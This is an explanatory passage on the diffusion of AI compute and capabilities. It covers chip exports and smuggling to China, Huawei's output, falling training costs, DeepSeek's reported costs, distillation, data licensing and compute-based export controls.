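In the end, China limited the trade. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because the government, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, had not approved large imports. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so the 600,000 chips have about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

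### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have also obtained chips illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the amount up to the end of 2025 in two ways:

- **From the export side.** Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it for cases that nobody had detected. The median result was 530,000.
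- **From the Chinese market.** Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sold, and added chips that buyers imported without a dealer. The median result was 700,000.

Combining the two gave 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about a third of all the compute in China, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If 200,000 H100-equivalents reached China in the known cases, the total would be 250,000 with 80 percent of smuggling detected and 2 million with 10 percent detected.

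Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Until recently, Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in other countries instead of smuggling them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how firms such as Megaspeed built data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. A US Commerce Department rule meant to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre now needs a licence to use advanced chips if it provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to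 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It is too early to tell how well the rule works.

### Can Huawei replace Nvidia in China?

Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, called Ascend. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its best model has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so its total output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

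Memory is the main constraint, because export controls also cover high-bandwidth memory and Chinese manufacturers have only begun to make it. Epoch AI's estimate of where Huawei gets its memory in 2026 shows how few chips China could make without foreign parts or a slower substitute:

| Memory | Ascend chips |
|---|---|
| Slower Chinese memory of other kinds | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
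| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese HBM production is growing quickly, but by 2028 Nvidia will probably still have 11 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply. It will also get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together these give Nvidia a 99-fold lead in computing power, so Huawei's output from Chinese memory alone would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made, its output would reach about 11 percent.

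Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on some kinds of work. If Huawei's newest chip costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it does less than a third as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300 but has as much memory bandwidth per dollar. It could therefore be fairly economical for generating a model's answers, where memory bandwidth is often the limit.

China can still train good models on its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, but on paper about five times the cluster that pretrained Beam. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. But Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips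 as buggy and poorly documented, and expects developers who can get Western chips to prefer them for several more years.

### Cheaper AI for everyone, and a lead for the largest

China's models are much closer to America's than its chip supply would suggest. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that they would catch up during 2025. They did not quite catch up, but by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind.

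Falling costs help all developers who are behind the leaders. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Training a model to a given level also gets cheaper as chips and methods improve.

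Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of such improvements. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that each developer can build something better with the same budget. Suppose a university can spend $100,000 on training, a start-up $10 million and a frontier developer $1 billion, and the cost of training for any given ability falls tenfold:

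| Ability | Cost before | Who can afford it | Cost after | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | $1 million | Start-up, frontier developer | $100,000 | All three |
| Fixing software bugs | $100 million | Frontier developer | $10 million | Start-up, frontier developer |
| Running a research project | $10 billion | Nobody | $1 billion | Frontier developer |

Start-ups can now do what only frontier developers could do before, but frontier developers have moved on to new capabilities. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore expect the developers with the most compute to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

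How long a follower has to wait depends on the gap in budgets, r, and the yearly fall in costs, k:

**delay in years = log r ÷ log k**

If training costs fall fourfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is 20 months behind, and one with a hundredth is 3.3 years behind. The delay grows if the leader's budget grows faster than the follower's. It also matters less in some markets than in others. A hospital may be content with last year's model for its paperwork, but a trading firm may lose money to any rival with a better one.

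### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million bought

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model for $5.6 million, which many commentators took as proof that advanced AI did not need large numbers of chips. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2,788,000 GPU hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The GPUs were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China.

The number of hours is believable. V3 took almost the same amount of compute as Beam's pretraining, so each chip would have had to sustain about 330 trillion FLOP/s. That is a third of an H100's 16-bit peak, which is normal for a large run.

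But the sum covers only the final run, as the policy analyst Gregory Allen told a committee of the US House of Representatives. It leaves out the hundreds of experiments DeepSeek ran to learn how to train the model. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to such work rather than to final training runs. If the final run took a fifth of DeepSeek's compute for the project, all of that compute would have cost $28 million. That figure excludes salaries and the added cost of buying the chips instead of renting them for two months. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $70 million at the H100's release price.

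Guo and colleagues report that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 added only $294,000, again excluding the cost of earlier experiments. A well-funded start-up could afford these costs, which supports the case for diffusion, but few university departments could.

Allen accepts that DeepSeek's success gives some support to the view that export controls failed to hold back China's AI companies. He rejects the conclusion that developers no longer need many advanced chips, since a company with more chips can use the same efficient methods on a larger scale.

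### Borrowing from stronger models

DeepSeek released V3 and R1 as open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters. A company that uses them avoids the cost of pretraining and pays only to adapt and run the model. Open-weight models can now do things that recently required a leading laboratory's best system. In a test by Epoch AI, the open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

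A developer can also train a small model on a stronger model's answers. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, and it scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest. The same base model scored only 47 percent when they instead trained it with the kind of reinforcement learning used for R1-Zero. Somebody still had to build the stronger model, but a follower could get much of the benefit for a small part of the cost.

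This may be why followers are closer to the leader than their budgets suggest. By the formula above, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget should be 20 months behind, but the best open-weight models trail by less. Published research and good engineers probably help too. Leading American companies hide much of their models' reasoning and forbid rivals to train on the models' answers, but the ban is hard to enforce when millions of people can ask the models questions.

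The technology has spread, but the income from it is not shared equally. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Those earnings help pay for the next generation of chips.

### Has data become an advantage again?

Developers trained early language models on text that cost almost nothing to collect, but they now pay for some of their training text. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books, and a court gave final approval in July 2026. A settlement of that size would ruin most start-ups, but it equals about two weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

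The law does not yet give owners of text a general right to payment. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that two California judges ruled in June 2025 that AI companies' training was fair use, although one said such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a competing service. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, but the case is still a clear example of a data owner keeping a rival out, which Hwang had expected to become harder.

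Some owners sell licences instead. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for text its users wrote. That is 0.4 percent of the $15 billion a year that Anthropic may pay xAI for chips. Prices like this suggest that ordinary text is useful but that no single collection is indispensable.

Records of people using AI may be worth more, because competitors cannot buy or download them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its model for suggesting edits on whether users accept the suggestions. In 2025 it reported that a new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28 percent more often. Lee's feedback loop, in which users improve a product that then attracts more users, fits this case well. The loop works best where users' choices quickly show whether an answer was good, as in programming.

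Developers also pay experts to write tasks for reinforcement learning. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. A developer needs many chips to produce attempts at these tasks, so the companies that already have the most chips can get the most from buying tasks.

### Policies on access to compute

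Governments have tried to widen access for researchers by paying for computers. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers time on public and commercial machines. Britain opened Isambard-AI in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. A university could use this much computing power to study fairly large models or train a modest one, but it is only about 0.3 percent of what OpenAI used at the end of that year. Public programmes of this size can narrow the gap between universities more easily than the gap between universities and companies.

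Export rules restrict access instead. Sastry and colleagues think governments can control hardware more easily than data or algorithms, for four reasons:

- **Detection.** Large data centres take up space and draw a lot of power. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite pictures of its cooling equipment, whereas a stolen dataset leaves nothing to photograph.
- **Exclusion.** A government can stop a shipment of chips, but it cannot recall a file that people have copied.
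- **Measurement.** Officials can count chips and compare their speeds. Two datasets of the same size may differ greatly in value.
- **Concentration.** Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that print them, so a rule has to bind only a few firms to be effective.

The Chinese case supports this argument only in part. Controls on memory and manufacturing equipment have limited Huawei's output, but smugglers may have supplied a third of China's compute, and chips rented abroad did not need to enter the country. Sastry and colleagues also warn that controls on compute can threaten privacy and concentrate power among those who run them.

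Better methods weaken any rule that depends on a fixed amount of compute. Suppose a government requires a licence for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because models trained with that much compute can do something dangerous. If the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could reach that ability after three years with 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as Beam's pretraining took. The government could lower the threshold, but it would then have to supervise many more developers.
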